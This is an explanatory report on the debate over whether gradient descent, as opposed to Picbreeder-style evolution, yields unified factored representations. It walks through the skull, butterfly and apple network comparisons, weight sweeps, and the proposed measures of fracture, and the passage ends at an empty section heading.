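# Can stochastic gradient descent find well-factored representations, or are evolutionary and other methods needed?

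## What are factored and entangled representations?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function gives the desired outputs. Two networks can give identical outputs but compute them very differently. A network's representation is the pattern of internal activity, and the weights producing it, by which the network encodes what it has learned. Some representations are orderly, with each regularity of the data stored in one place, while others are tangled. Most networks today learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant, and researchers disagree about whether this procedure can find orderly representations or whether evolutionary search or some other method is needed.

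A network that draws a symmetrical skull may hold one description of an eye socket and use it on both sides, or it may hold two descriptions, built up separately, that happen to match. The picture looks the same either way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared a skull-drawing network bred by visitors to a website with a second network trained by gradient descent to copy its picture, and found the first orderly inside and the second tangled.

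### Networks and two ways of adjusting them

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs x₁ … xₙ by a weight w₁ … wₙ, adds the results and applies a fixed function φ, called the activation function, to the sum. Its output is therefore φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). Hidden neurons are the ones between the network's inputs and its outputs. The training error, or loss, L(w) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones when its weights are w. For a picture, the loss can be the squared difference in colour, averaged over the pixels.

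Gradient descent lowers that number step by step. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for every weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight increases, and each step moves all the weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the data consist of N examples with individual errors ℓ₁ … ℓ_N, full-batch gradient descent uses all of them at every step:

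∇L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

SGD puts a small random sample B, a minibatch, in place of the whole:

w ← w − η (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} ∇ℓᵢ(w)

The sampled gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it at individual steps, so the weights follow a noisy path. Kumar and colleagues refer to "conventional SGD" throughout their paper, but they computed the error on all 256 × 256 pixels at each of 100,000 training steps. Strictly speaking, this is full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise.

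An evolutionary algorithm works without computing a gradient. It starts from a set of candidate networks and makes copies with random changes to their weights or connections, sometimes combining two parents. It then selects some of the offspring and repeats the process with them. Selection can be based on a numerical score or a person's taste, as in dog breeding. Unlike gradient descent, which needs an error to reduce, an evolutionary algorithm needs only some way to prefer one candidate to another, and that preference can change from one generation to the next.

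### Unified or fractured, factored or entangled

A unified factored representation (UFR) encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and it keeps independent aspects separate. A fractured entangled representation (FER) encodes the same regularity several times, and independent aspects interfere with each other. Each name combines two properties, and a representation can have one without the other.

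A representation is unified if it stores a thing once and fractured if it stores the same thing more than once. For example, two networks could draw the row of pixels that crosses the skull's two eyes. Let x be the horizontal position measured from the middle, and let g be a function that is highest at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. One network computes g(|x| − c), for some positive c, and the other computes the larger of g(x − a) and g(x + b). When a = b = c, their outputs are identical at every x. But increasing c in the first network moves both eyes outward together, while increasing a in the second moves only one eye. The first network is unified because the match between the eyes is part of its structure, whereas the second is fractured and its eyes match only because training gave a and b the same value.

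A representation is factored if things that can vary independently have separate controls, and entangled if they share controls. A network might compute a whole face from |x|, which makes it unified with respect to symmetry, but still be entangled because the same weights control the size of the eyes and the width of the mouth. Widening the mouth would then also enlarge the eyes. By contrast, a network with separate weights for the left eye, the right eye and the mouth is factored, because each part can change while the others stay the same, but it is also fractured, because it stores the shape of an eye twice.

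Both properties apply to more than pictures. Kumar and colleagues give the example of counting. A model's concept of counting would be fractured if it used one mechanism to count bricks and a separate one to count apples, and entangled if the kind of object disturbed the count.

A unified representation can describe something that isn't perfectly regular, by storing the common pattern once and adding the exceptions to it. The skull in the experiment, for example, is slightly lopsided. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues point out that although the human heart sits on one side of the body, DNA does not contain two unrelated plans for the left and right halves.

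Factoring also doesn't require one neuron for each aspect. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes this precise for a network that has to track several independent parts of the process behind its data. Suppose part n has dₙ possible states. A network that tracked the probability of every joint combination would need d₁ × d₂ × … dimensions of activity. A network that tracked each part in a separate subspace, at right angles to the others, would need only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. For ten parts with two states each, that is 1,024 dimensions against 10, and the smaller space loses no information as long as the parts are independent. The paper concludes that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn the factored form. This addresses only half of the definition of UFR, because subspaces at right angles keep the parts separate, but the weights that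 compute what goes into them could still duplicate work.

### Neighbouring ideas

Four other terms describe something close to this and are easy to confuse with it.

Compression is the concept closest to factoring, since a unified representation is shorter than a fractured one, other things equal. But Kumar and colleagues argue that the shortest representation isn't necessarily the best. The most compressed network for a picture of one particular skull might have no weight that closes an eye or widens the jaw, because a single still picture doesn't require those movements. A factored representation still has such controls.

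Sparsity means that most weights are zero, or that most neurons are inactive at any moment. A sparse network can still contain two copies of the same computation.

A network is modular if its neurons fall into groups with few connections between them. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Kumar and colleagues note that this separation might help disentangle functions, but might equally force several experts to learn the same principle separately, which would make the model both modular and fractured.

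In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Kumar and colleagues suspect that superposition results from fractured and entangled circuitry, but the definitions do not require this link. A network with too few neurons may store its features in overlapping directions and still encode each one only once. It may also encode one feature five times even when it has neurons to spare.

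### Networks that draw pictures

The networks in the skull experiment draw images in an unusual way that lets you see at a glance what a hidden neuron does, which isn't possible in most networks. They are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which take the position of one pixel and return that pixel's colour. The inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, each running from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre (multiplied by 1.4 in the version used here), and a constant bias of 1. The outputs are hue, saturation and value (brightness). Running the network at every pixel produces the whole image, at any resolution.

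Most networks use the same activation function in nearly all their hidden neurons. A CPPN mixes several, and *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) lists cosine, sine, Gaussian, identity and sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). The choice of functions makes some patterns more likely. A Gaussian is a bump-shaped curve with the same value at x and −x. If a Gaussian neuron receives x, anything that depends on x only through that neuron is symmetrical, as with |x| in the example of the two eyes. Sines produce repetition, and a sine added to a Gaussian produces repetition with variation. These functions are not enough by themselves to produce a recognizable picture. When Secretan and colleagues let CPPNs evolve under random selection, the pictures had visible structure but resembled nothing familiar.

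A hidden neuron in a CPPN also has a value at every pixel, so its values can be plotted as a picture. This picture shows the neuron's output for every input the network ever receives. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to make such a plot. Because the finished skull likewise shows the CPPN's output for every input, Kumar and colleagues compare it to the entire behaviour of a large model, not to a single image from an image generator.

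### NEAT and Picbreeder

The CPPNs on the website came from an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes the wiring of networks along with their weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002), NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, so every input connects directly to the output. Mutations can adjust or replace existing weights, join two unconnected neurons with a randomly weighted connection, or split a connection by switching it off and putting a new neuron in its place. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves nearly as it did before, and later generations have time to make use of the new neuron.

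Networks therefore grow from small to large, and when they are selected by a numerical score, they grow only where growth raises that score. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden neuron is enough. NEAT found a solution in all 100 runs, using 2.35 hidden neurons on average.

Crossing two parent networks can lose neurons, because a network's hidden neurons can be in any order without affecting what it computes. Three hidden neurons, for example, allow six versions of the same network. If one parent's neurons are in the order A, B, C and the other's are in the order C, B, A, a simple cross can produce C, B, C and lose A. NEAT avoids this by giving every new connection a serial number and matching the parents' connections by number. (This problem is separate from the difference between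 UFR and FER, which renumbering can't remove.) The original algorithm also sorted networks into species to protect new structures from early competition. Picbreeder left that out because its users' differing tastes already kept the pictures diverse.

On the Picbreeder website, a visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and got 15 new ones, mutated from the chosen parents and crossed if there were several. Visitors could publish pictures they liked to a public gallery. Anyone else could then branch from a published picture by copying its network and breeding from the copy. Branching solved a problem with earlier systems of this kind, in which a single person tired after 10 or 20 generations, usually before anything notable had appeared.

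Secretan and colleagues, who built the site, opened it on 1 August 2007 and reported on its first three years. By August 2010 it held more than 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them descended from another published picture. The average picture came out of a session of about 20 generations, but with its ancestors counted it had about 151 generations behind it. Its network was small by present standards, at roughly 50 nodes and 147 connections. The full archive is larger. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, who rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in the place of the visitors, work with 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry, up to the site's end around 2016. (They put the launch in 2008.)

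No one set a target for Picbreeder users, so someone who was breeding an image of an egg and got something like a teapot could go on to breed teapots. Researchers call this open-ended search, which collects interesting results and builds on them without a fixed final goal. Training a network by gradient descent to copy a finished skull image has a fixed goal from the first step, and researchers disagree about whether that explains the network's entangled representation.

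### The positions in the dispute

Much of deep learning implicitly assumes that a network that performs well must also have well-organised internal representations. Kumar and colleagues call this belief representational optimism, and its usual form is that good representations come with scale. Some evidence supports it, including grokking, in which a network begins to generalise to unseen cases long after it has fitted its training data. Kumar and colleagues accept that grokking may sometimes turn a fractured representation into a unified one, but say that nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

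They argue that SGD tends towards FER "in the absence of any special intervention", but not that it always produces entangled representations. The networks they trained are small, and each learned one picture. They say that regularisation, other architectures or much more data might change the outcome. If *Transformers learn factored representations* is right, SGD can find representations that meet the factored half of the definition.

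In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) argue that a modified gradient descent can find well-factored representations where the plain version does not. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both papers, so this is more a change of direction than a rebuttal. The modification is a regulariser, a term added to the training error that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This one favours networks whose internal activity a second network can compress, that is, pass through a narrow bottleneck and rebuild on the other side. The skull compresses well but cannot wink, so compressible activity may not always be factored. The paper's evidence is what the trained networks look like inside and how much sooner they generalise.

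The remaining position is that factored representations require a different kind of search. Kumar and colleagues lean this way without committing to it. They think Picbreeder's open-ended style may matter more than NEAT does. This is the hardest of these claims to establish because Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in several ways at once. Its networks grow, people do the selecting, and the goal can change at any time, so an orderly representation of a skull doesn't show which of these differences produced it.

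## What did the comparison of evolved and trained networks show?

The comparison began as a side observation. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Kenneth Stanley, who helped build Picbreeder, recalls that the site's networks looked as if an engineer had wired them by hand. In the skull network, for example, a single connection opened and closed the mouth. Years later, Stanley and Joel Lehman trained ordinary networks to copy some of the pictures, mainly to see what would happen, and the copies were badly disorganized inside. They formed the hypothesis about gradient descent afterwards to explain what they had seen.

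Kumar and colleagues published the full comparison in May 2025 and a revised version in October 2026. For each of three Picbreeder pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), they compared the evolved network with one of the same architecture trained from random weights.

### Giving both networks the same architecture

NEAT leaves behind networks of irregular shape. A neuron near the inputs may connect directly to one near the outputs, and most pairs of neurons have no connection at all. Gradient descent more often works on a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which the neurons stand in layers and each one receives a connection from every neuron in the layer before it and from nowhere else. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewrote each evolved network as an MLP that computes exactly the same thing. They call this layerization. (A 2021 thesis by Büdenbender had already used the procedure to run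 NEAT networks efficiently, and they reinvented it independently.)

They first sort the neurons so that each one comes after everything that feeds it, and put neurons that don't depend on each other into the same layer. Then they find the last layer that uses each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 feeds one in layer 7. In the evolved network the connection skips the layers in between, but an MLP doesn't allow that, so layers 3 to 6 each get an identity neuron, which outputs whatever it receives. Finally, they copy the evolved weights into the matching places, set the weight into each identity neuron to 1, and set all other weights to 0. Each neuron keeps its own activation function, so a single layer may contain sines, Gaussians and identities.

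Let w* stand for the resulting weights. The target picture is the evolved network's own output, so the error at w* is exactly zero:

L(w*) = 0

The space that gradient descent searches therefore contains a factored solution, and no other setting of the weights fits the image better. If gradient descent finds a different solution, the cause can't be that the architecture was too small or lacked the right functions.

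The guarantee covers only whether the solution exists, not how easy it is to reach. An MLP has room for many more connections than the evolved network uses. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which reports further experiments on the same three pictures, shows an MLP with 5,477 weights, more than 30 times the number of connections in an average Picbreeder network. Most entries in w* are therefore zero, so a search that begins with a random value in every position starts far from w*.

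Kumar and colleagues drew the starting weights from the standard LeCun normal distribution, which gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. The loss was the mean squared error in colour over all pixels of a 256 × 256 image. They trained for 100,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.003, or 0.0003 for the apple. The error fell smoothly for all three pictures, and the copies match the originals by eye.

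### What the hidden neurons show

Kumar and colleagues printed the whole inside of each network as a sheet of small pictures, one for each hidden neuron.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Different neurons show the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Each of these features appears once and shapes the skull as a whole, so the left and right halves don't have separate chains of neurons. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and most of the patterns on the sheet are repeats because the identity neurons pass the same pattern from layer to layer.

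The trained skull network has the same 12 layers below its output, but the symmetry between the skull's two halves appears only in the finished picture, not in any of those layers. Many hidden neurons show fine, rapidly alternating patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the network has far more distinct patterns than the picture requires.

The difference in the number of distinct patterns is weaker evidence than it looks, because layerization puts exact copies into the evolved network by construction. A network that starts from random weights will hardly ever contain an exact copy, so the trained network would probably have had more distinct patterns even if it had found a fairly orderly solution. The appearance of the patterns is more informative than their number.

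The butterfly gives a similar result. The evolved network becomes symmetrical early and specifies each aspect of the butterfly once, whereas the trained network encodes the left and right wings separately, building them from many high-frequency pieces. Sheppard and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 50,000 full-batch steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They again got irregular neurons that don't reflect the butterfly's symmetry. The two papers share authors, so the repetition isn't fully independent, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular training run.

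The apple tests the factored half of UFR more than the unified half, because separating the parts matters more here than symmetry. The evolved network encodes the apple's stem and body separately in its early layers and combines them later. It also encodes the background separately. In the trained network, nearly every neuron contributes to the stem, the body and the background, which are mixed together throughout.

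### Changing one weight at a time

Besides using pictures of neurons to see how a network builds its output, Kumar and colleagues used weight sweeps to see how that output changes when a weight changes. They varied one weight in small steps, kept all the others fixed, and redrew the output image at each step. Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced this method for Picbreeder networks in 2018.

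In the evolved skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and leaves the rest of the face alone. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry smoothly and leaves most of the face unchanged. Varying weights in the evolved butterfly network changes the butterfly's shape on both sides at once. In the evolved apple network, some weights control the background, the body or the stem independently, and one only swings the stem around the top of the apple.

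The trained skull network has no such controls. Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show that sweeping a weight might dent one cheek or make an eye disappear, and Kumar and colleagues report that sweeping any of the weights produces a similarly meaningless distortion. In the trained butterfly network, sweeps often break the symmetry between the wings.

The trained apple network is a milder case, which makes it a better illustration of entanglement. It has something close to the right controls, but each one also changes unrelated features. Some weights change the size of the apple, much as a weight in the evolved network might, but they also change the stem. Others change the colour of the stem along with the colour of the background.

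Kumar and colleagues also swept random directions in weight space, to answer the objection that single weights and neurons are the wrong things to examine. They found the same contrast between the evolved and trained networks.

Stanley takes the sweeps to show what lies near each network. He argues that everything near the evolved skull is still a skull, while a search from the trained skull towards some other face would have to pass through garbage images. But a sweep changes one weight, or moves the weights in one random direction, without regard to the result. Further training by gradient descent would change all the weights together, in whichever direction lowers the new error. The sweeps therefore show how each network responds to blind changes, the kind evolution makes, and are only indirect evidence of how hard it would be to teach the trained network a new face by gradient descent.

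### Simpler neurons and the original wiring

An MLP that mixes sines, Gaussians and identities within one layer is unusual, and the mixture might be what hinders gradient descent. So Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with a common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The results again looked fractured and entangled for all three pictures. In the skull network, the hidden neurons resembled skulls this time, but they were overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out in the final layers.

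Repeating the comparison with ReLU networks rules out the odd mixture of activation functions as the sole cause. But it loses the guarantee, which layerization provided, that the trained network can represent the evolved solution exactly, because that solution uses functions that a ReLU network can only approximate. A ReLU network can still easily represent symmetry. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of x, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and anything the network computes from |x| alone is the same for x and −x.

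Kumar and colleagues also tried to train a network to reproduce the skull using the original wiring evolved by NEAT, without layerization. They ran gradient descent from three different sets of random weights. All three runs got stuck in local minima, where every small step makes the error worse even though much better solutions exist elsewhere, and none reproduced the skull. Kumar and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can't make proper use of the evolved architecture even when it is given that architecture at the start.

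However, these runs provide little evidence about factoring. If a network never learned to draw the skull, we can't use it to tell whether gradient descent would have represented the skull well. The runs do provide evidence that sparse, irregular networks are hard to train.

A later experiment by Do and colleagues had more success. They took an evolved network in its layered form, kept the weights of exactly 0 and 1, which record the wiring, and trained the rest with Adam from random values. With suitable settings, the hidden neurons were partly orderly, and a striking number were symmetrical about the vertical axis. Do and colleagues describe this structure as fragile, and training never reached the original evolved solution. Still, some of the order seems to come from the wiring, and the three failed runs don't show that gradient descent can't exploit that wiring.

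### How much three pictures can establish

The two networks that produce the skull image are enough to refute the idea that perfect output guarantees orderly internal representations. But the claim that SGD *tends* towards FER is about frequency, so it matters how Kumar and colleagues chose their examples and what they required each network to do.

Kumar and colleagues can point to the 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that factored controls were common in Picbreeder networks. Stanley puts the number of networks with this property in the thousands. The evolved networks behind the skull, the butterfly and the apple are therefore not exceptional in having it, though those pictures are among the most notable finds in the Picbreeder archive. The evidence on trained networks comes only from networks trained to reproduce the same three pictures, with some variation in the training.

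People also bred these pictures, and breeding may favour the robustness to weight changes that the sweeps measure. If a network's picture turns to noise whenever a weight changes, visitors will find little to like in its offspring, and its line will probably die out. If the offspring are still recognisable, the line is more likely to continue. The evolved skull network came from a long series of such choices, so it isn't surprising that it withstands changes to its weights. Kumar and colleagues would probably agree, since they expect open-ended search to favour networks that adapt easily. But nothing in the training of its counterpart rewarded that ability, so the sweeps test both networks on a kind of change that only the evolved one's ancestors had to survive.

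Well-factored representations may not require human breeders. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull bred by AI models in Earle and colleagues' rebuilt Picbreeder changes smoothly when its network is perturbed, and is less fractured than a skull that gradient descent produced directly. But this is only one more skull, and the models may well have picked up human taste from the human pictures and text they learned from.

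A more serious limitation is that each trained network had only one picture to learn. Its training data contained every pixel it would later have to produce, so it never had to generalise. A table of 65,536 colours would have achieved zero error, and the loss did not reward representing the resemblance between the left and right halves. One could say that gradient descent did what the loss required, and that a network trained on many different skulls would benefit from storing the shape of an eye only once.

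Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this by training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, with an extra input to say which one to draw. They think it conceivable that the representation would at some point flip from fractured to unified, and equally conceivable that more examples would just produce more FER with a lower error. They leave the experiment to future work, though it is the one that would bring their set-up closest to ordinary machine learning. They also point out that the evolved networks had even less to learn from. Nobody showed those networks a skull with its mouth open or one eye shut, yet they have controls for both features.

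The choice of target also favours evolution. A CPPN with mixed activation functions originally drew each picture, so a compact solution in that style was certain to exist, which is not guaranteed for an arbitrary photograph. Do and colleagues similarly call the evidence for UFR limited because the pictures are synthetic and curated by humans. Having a fixed target may matter too. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and its networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. If evolution also does worse when it has to copy, some of the contrast between the evolved and trained skull networks may come from copying a target rather than from using gradient descent.

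### Judging by eye

Kumar and colleagues do not quantify how fractured or entangled a network is. They judge by looking at the printed images of neurons and the sweeps, and readers have to do the same. Stanley concedes that a measure would be better and knows that its absence irritates people, but he thinks the difference between the evolved and trained networks is too plain to ignore in the meantime.

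Nobody is likely to confuse the two skull networks, but two moderately tangled networks would be hard to rank by eye. Do and colleagues tried to score networks without relying on human judgement. They changed each non-zero weight of a network a little and asked a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images, whether the result still showed a skull, a butterfly or an apple. A network's score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes. Networks trained by gradient descent and then thinned out with three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures. This agrees with what Kumar and colleagues saw in their unpruned networks. However, the score covers only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by orderly, since a weight with no visible effect would pass the test just as well as one that opens the skull's mouth.

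Another worry is that the authors chose which sweeps to print and could have cherry-picked them. They say they tried to show both methods "in their best light" while keeping the selection representative of the majority of sweeps. They have also published their code and all the sweeps for all three pictures, which is a good answer to this worry because anyone can check the selection against the full set.

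Some critics have suggested to Stanley that the tangle might be good in a way people can't see by looking at it. Stanley finds this implausible. Engineers and evolution both benefit from keeping separate things separate, and a defender of the tangle would have to explain what is good about a network in which any change ruins the face. The sweeps make it hard to maintain that the tangle is good for the skull, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that it is harmless as long as nobody wants to change the picture.

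### From one picture to a whole model

Kumar and colleagues connect the tiny skull networks to large models by comparing the finished picture to a large model's entire behaviour. In this analogy, the evolved network corresponds to an existing human brain, and the trained network corresponds to a language model that learns to imitate the brain's responses over a vast range of inputs. They call the trained skull an "imposter" because its responses are all correct but its internals are nothing like the original's. A language model might likewise give good answers everywhere and still be badly organised internally, and no benchmark would reveal this, because benchmarks measure only answers.

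Kumar and colleagues describe the analogy between the skull network and language models as imperfect. Its weakest point is coverage. The skull network was trained on every one of its inputs 100,000 times, while a language model is trained on only a minute fraction of the texts that people may later give it. If a language model has one way of counting bricks and another for apples, it may have none for a third object that never came up in training. Fracture can therefore cause visible errors in a language model, and training on varied data at least somewhat favours a general mechanism. The skull network never receives an unfamiliar input, so its tangled representation causes no errors and training does nothing to remove it. Kumar and colleagues reply that as coverage improves, the errors may vanish while the fracture remains, and they offer some inconsistent answers from language models as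 hints that this happens.

The networks in the paper are also far smaller than language models. Stanley readily acknowledges this, saying they have dozens to hundreds of connections while a language model has billions. Those figures fit the evolved networks, but the dense networks trained by gradient descent are larger, though still tiny compared with a language model. Stanley thinks the gap leaves equal room to hope that scale will fix the problem and to fear that it won't.

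Two further differences limit how far the skull result applies to language models. First, layerization gives factored weights for the skull in the same architecture that gradient descent trained, which shows that a better solution was available. Nobody has such weights for a language model. Second, the architectures differ. An MLP that takes pixel coordinates as input has nothing built in that makes it treat the left side like the right, so any reuse has to come from the weights it learns. A transformer applies the same weights to a word at any position in a text, which gives it one kind of reuse before training begins.

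## How can one tell whether a representation is factored?

The pictures of neurons and the single-weight sweeps both rest on the assumption that a single neuron or weight is a sensible thing to examine. But a network can spread a feature over several neurons, and then a tidy code looks untidy when inspected neuron by neuron. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues take up this objection, which concerns the basis, the set of axes along which one describes a layer's activity.

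### Rotating a layer

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one holding the size of the skull's eyes, e, and the other the width of its mouth, m. The next layer draws the eyes from one neuron and the mouth from the other, so the code is perfectly factored. Now mix the two values by a rotation, so that the neurons hold

h₁ = 0.6e − 0.8m and h₂ = 0.8e + 0.6m

and let the next layer's weights rotate them back:

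e = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and m = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

If e is 10 and m is 5, the neurons hold 2 and 11, and the next layer recovers 10 and 5, so the picture is unchanged. The same is true for every e and m. But raising h₁ by 1 enlarges the eyes by 0.6 and narrows the mouth by 0.8, so a test of single neurons would suggest entanglement. The separate controls still exist, but along other directions. For example, raising h₁ by 0.6 and h₂ by 0.8 together enlarges the eyes by 1 and leaves the mouth unchanged.

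This trick works only if the values stay unchanged between the mixing and the unmixing. But most neurons apply an activation function, each to its own sum. If e = 5 and m = 10, the mixed sums are −5 and 10. ReLU turns the −5 into 0, so the next layer recovers eyes of 8 and a mouth of 6 instead of 5 and 10. A ReLU network therefore can't, in general, replace a tidy code with a rotated one and still draw the same picture. It can reorder its neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, but neither change mixes features.

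Activation functions distinguish the neurons' own axes from other directions, but they don't force features to lie along those axes, because the next layer takes weighted sums and can recover a feature from any direction. For example, the two ReLU neurons that add up to the symmetric function |x| each look lopsided when plotted. The layerized skull network also contains many identity neurons, which are linear. Training could rotate a group of them within a layer without increasing the loss, and random starting weights don't favor aligning features with individual neurons.

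Rotation can't hide everything, though. Any weighted sum of left-right symmetrical patterns is itself symmetrical, so if all the features in a layer were symmetrical, every neuron would look symmetrical however the axes were rotated. No layer of the trained skull network is like this. Its layers could also carry an asymmetrical feature, such as the x coordinate, that the rotation has mixed into every neuron. But that wouldn't explain the fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which a sum of a few smooth patterns can't produce. Kumar and colleagues give these patterns as their main reason for doubting that a rotation would reveal hidden order.

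### Principal components and random directions

Kumar and colleagues also tried to undo a possible rotation. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a layer's activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the remaining activity varies most, and so on. They computed these directions for each layer of the trained skull network from its activity at every pixel, and plotted each direction as if it were a neuron. The patterns looked slightly more organised than those of the individual neurons, but far less orderly than those of the evolved network.

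PCA can miss a factored code, however, because it finds directions by their variance, whether or not they are meaningful. In the two-neuron example, suppose that e and m are uncorrelated. If e has a variance of 4 and m a variance of 1, PCA recovers them exactly from the mixed neurons. If both have a variance of 1, so does every direction in the layer, and PCA cannot distinguish e and m from any other pair of perpendicular directions. PCA can also fail if the factors are correlated, since it always returns uncorrelated directions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that PCA is only one of many transformations and that an exhaustive study would have to cover the others. They show PCA results only for the trained skull, so we don't know how orderly the evolved network would look after PCA.

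Their other reply was to sweep random directions. They picked a random layer and moved one column of its weight matrix (the weights that connect one neuron to a neighbouring layer) along a random unit vector. This is equivalent to rotating the weight matrix at random and then sweeping one weight of the result, so it favours no particular set of axes. The contrast between the two networks remained, and the evolved one kept its left-right symmetry.

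This is good evidence about symmetry but weaker evidence about separate controls. A random direction mixes the eyes and the mouth even in the tidy version of the two-neuron layer, so a mixed result doesn't show that a factored direction is missing. The problem grows with the number of neurons. In a layer of n neurons, a random unit vector overlaps with any given direction by about 1/√n, which is 0.2 for 25 neurons, so a random sweep mostly changes other things. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a factored code is unlikely to appear under any transformation, but their sweeps sampled directions without searching for factored ones.

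A search would look for the direction that widens the mouth most while changing the rest of the face least. It would need limits, because if it could adjust every weight freely, it could make almost any network draw an open mouth, which would amount to retraining the network. A fair version might allow only a single direction in one layer and test whether the mouth opens smoothly along it.

### Asking an AI judge

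Do and colleagues used the single-weight sweep to define a compositional score. It is the share of non-zero weights for which a vision-language model still recognises the object after the weight is changed by a small fixed amount δ.

Do and colleagues use δ = 0.5 for the Picbreeder pictures and δ = 1 for other images, such as a car and a cat. The judge is Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model. They say the score is imperfect but reliable enough for comparing networks, because it agrees with what they see in the pictures of neurons.

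The score depends heavily on δ. With a tiny δ every network would score 1, and with a huge one nearly every network would score close to 0. The score also depends on the size of the weights, which may have nothing to do with organisation. Suppose a signal passes through an identity neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, which multiplies it by 6. Weights of 20 and 0.3 would do the same. Adding 0.5 to the output weight raises the multiplier to 7 in the first case and to 16 in the second. Two networks with the same code that differ only in such a rescaling could therefore get different scores. Do and colleagues report no results for other values of δ on the same picture, or for other judges.

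The judge's question also matters. The paper defines a "yes" as meaning that the object is still recognisable, but under the printed prompt the judge decides whether the changed picture shows "a meaningful semantic change", so a "yes" would mean the opposite. This may be a slip in the write-up, but the two questions also differ in substance. For example, a weight that opens a skull's mouth is a prime example of a factored control. It would pass if the judge had to recognise a skull, but fail if the judge had to find no meaningful change.

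Even with the recognition question, the score measures how robust the object's identity is more than how well the network separates the object's factors. An entangled weight that both enlarges the eyes and widens the mouth would pass. Duplication might even raise the score. If five circuits each contribute a fifth of an eye, damage to one leaves most of the eye in place, whereas damage to a single shared circuit can ruin both eyes. A high score could therefore come from a unified representation or from redundancy, though a score near zero shows that the network is fragile.

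Measurement is easier if the experimenter knows the true factors. In a separate simulation, Do and colleagues trained networks to draw 8 × 8 images by adding up stripe patterns, with one on-off input for each pattern. They could check whether each neuron in the first hidden layer followed one input or several. A neuron's selectivity is its largest squared correlation with any input, divided by the sum of its squared correlations with all the inputs. They averaged selectivity over the active neurons and rescaled it so that 0 means each neuron correlates equally strongly with every input and 1 means each correlates with only one.

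If e and m are independent and equally variable in the example of the eyes and the mouth, the tidy layer scores 1 on this measure. Each neuron in the rotated layer has squared correlations of 0.36 and 0.64 with the two factors, which gives a score of 0.28 after rescaling. Do and colleagues call a network compositional if it scores above 0.6, so the rotation alone would change this layer's class. Selectivity also doesn't measure whether a representation is unified, because two neurons that both follow the same factor perfectly each score 1.

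### Measuring how much a neuron fluctuates

The most visible fault of the trained networks is that their neurons' activations fluctuate rapidly from pixel to pixel. This is easy to measure with total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in a neuron's activation map. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 has a total variation of 6, while the same values in the order 0, 3, 0, 3, 1, 2, 1, 2 have a total variation of 14. Doubling a neuron's activity doubles its total variation, so one has to bring all the maps to a common scale before comparing them.

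Sheppard and colleagues mention a 2026 honours thesis by Kevin Xu at the University of Texas at Austin, *Measuring and mitigating fractured entangled representations in neural networks*, that applies total variation to the activations of networks that draw pictures. The basis objection applies only partly to this measure. Mixing a few smooth maps can't give a very jagged one, so if the neurons' activations fluctuate wildly, no rotation will make the whole layer smooth.

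But a map can be smooth without symmetry or reuse. The lopsided row 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 has a total variation of only 3, half that of the symmetrical row. The same problem arises with the two ways of drawing a pair of eyes from the start of this report. In the unified network, one neuron computes g(|x| − c) and its map has two bumps. In the fractured network, two neurons each draw one bump, so each has about half the total variation, and the fractured network scores better on these neurons. A well-organised network that draws a row of teeth or a striped wing would also score badly, because the subject itself fluctuates.

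Fracture is also hard to measure by looking for duplicate neurons. The neurons for the left and right eyes are active at different pixels, so their maps hardly overlap even though both encode the same shape. To notice the duplication, one has to mirror one of the maps before comparing them, which requires knowing in advance to look for mirror symmetry.

### Why data alone can't settle it

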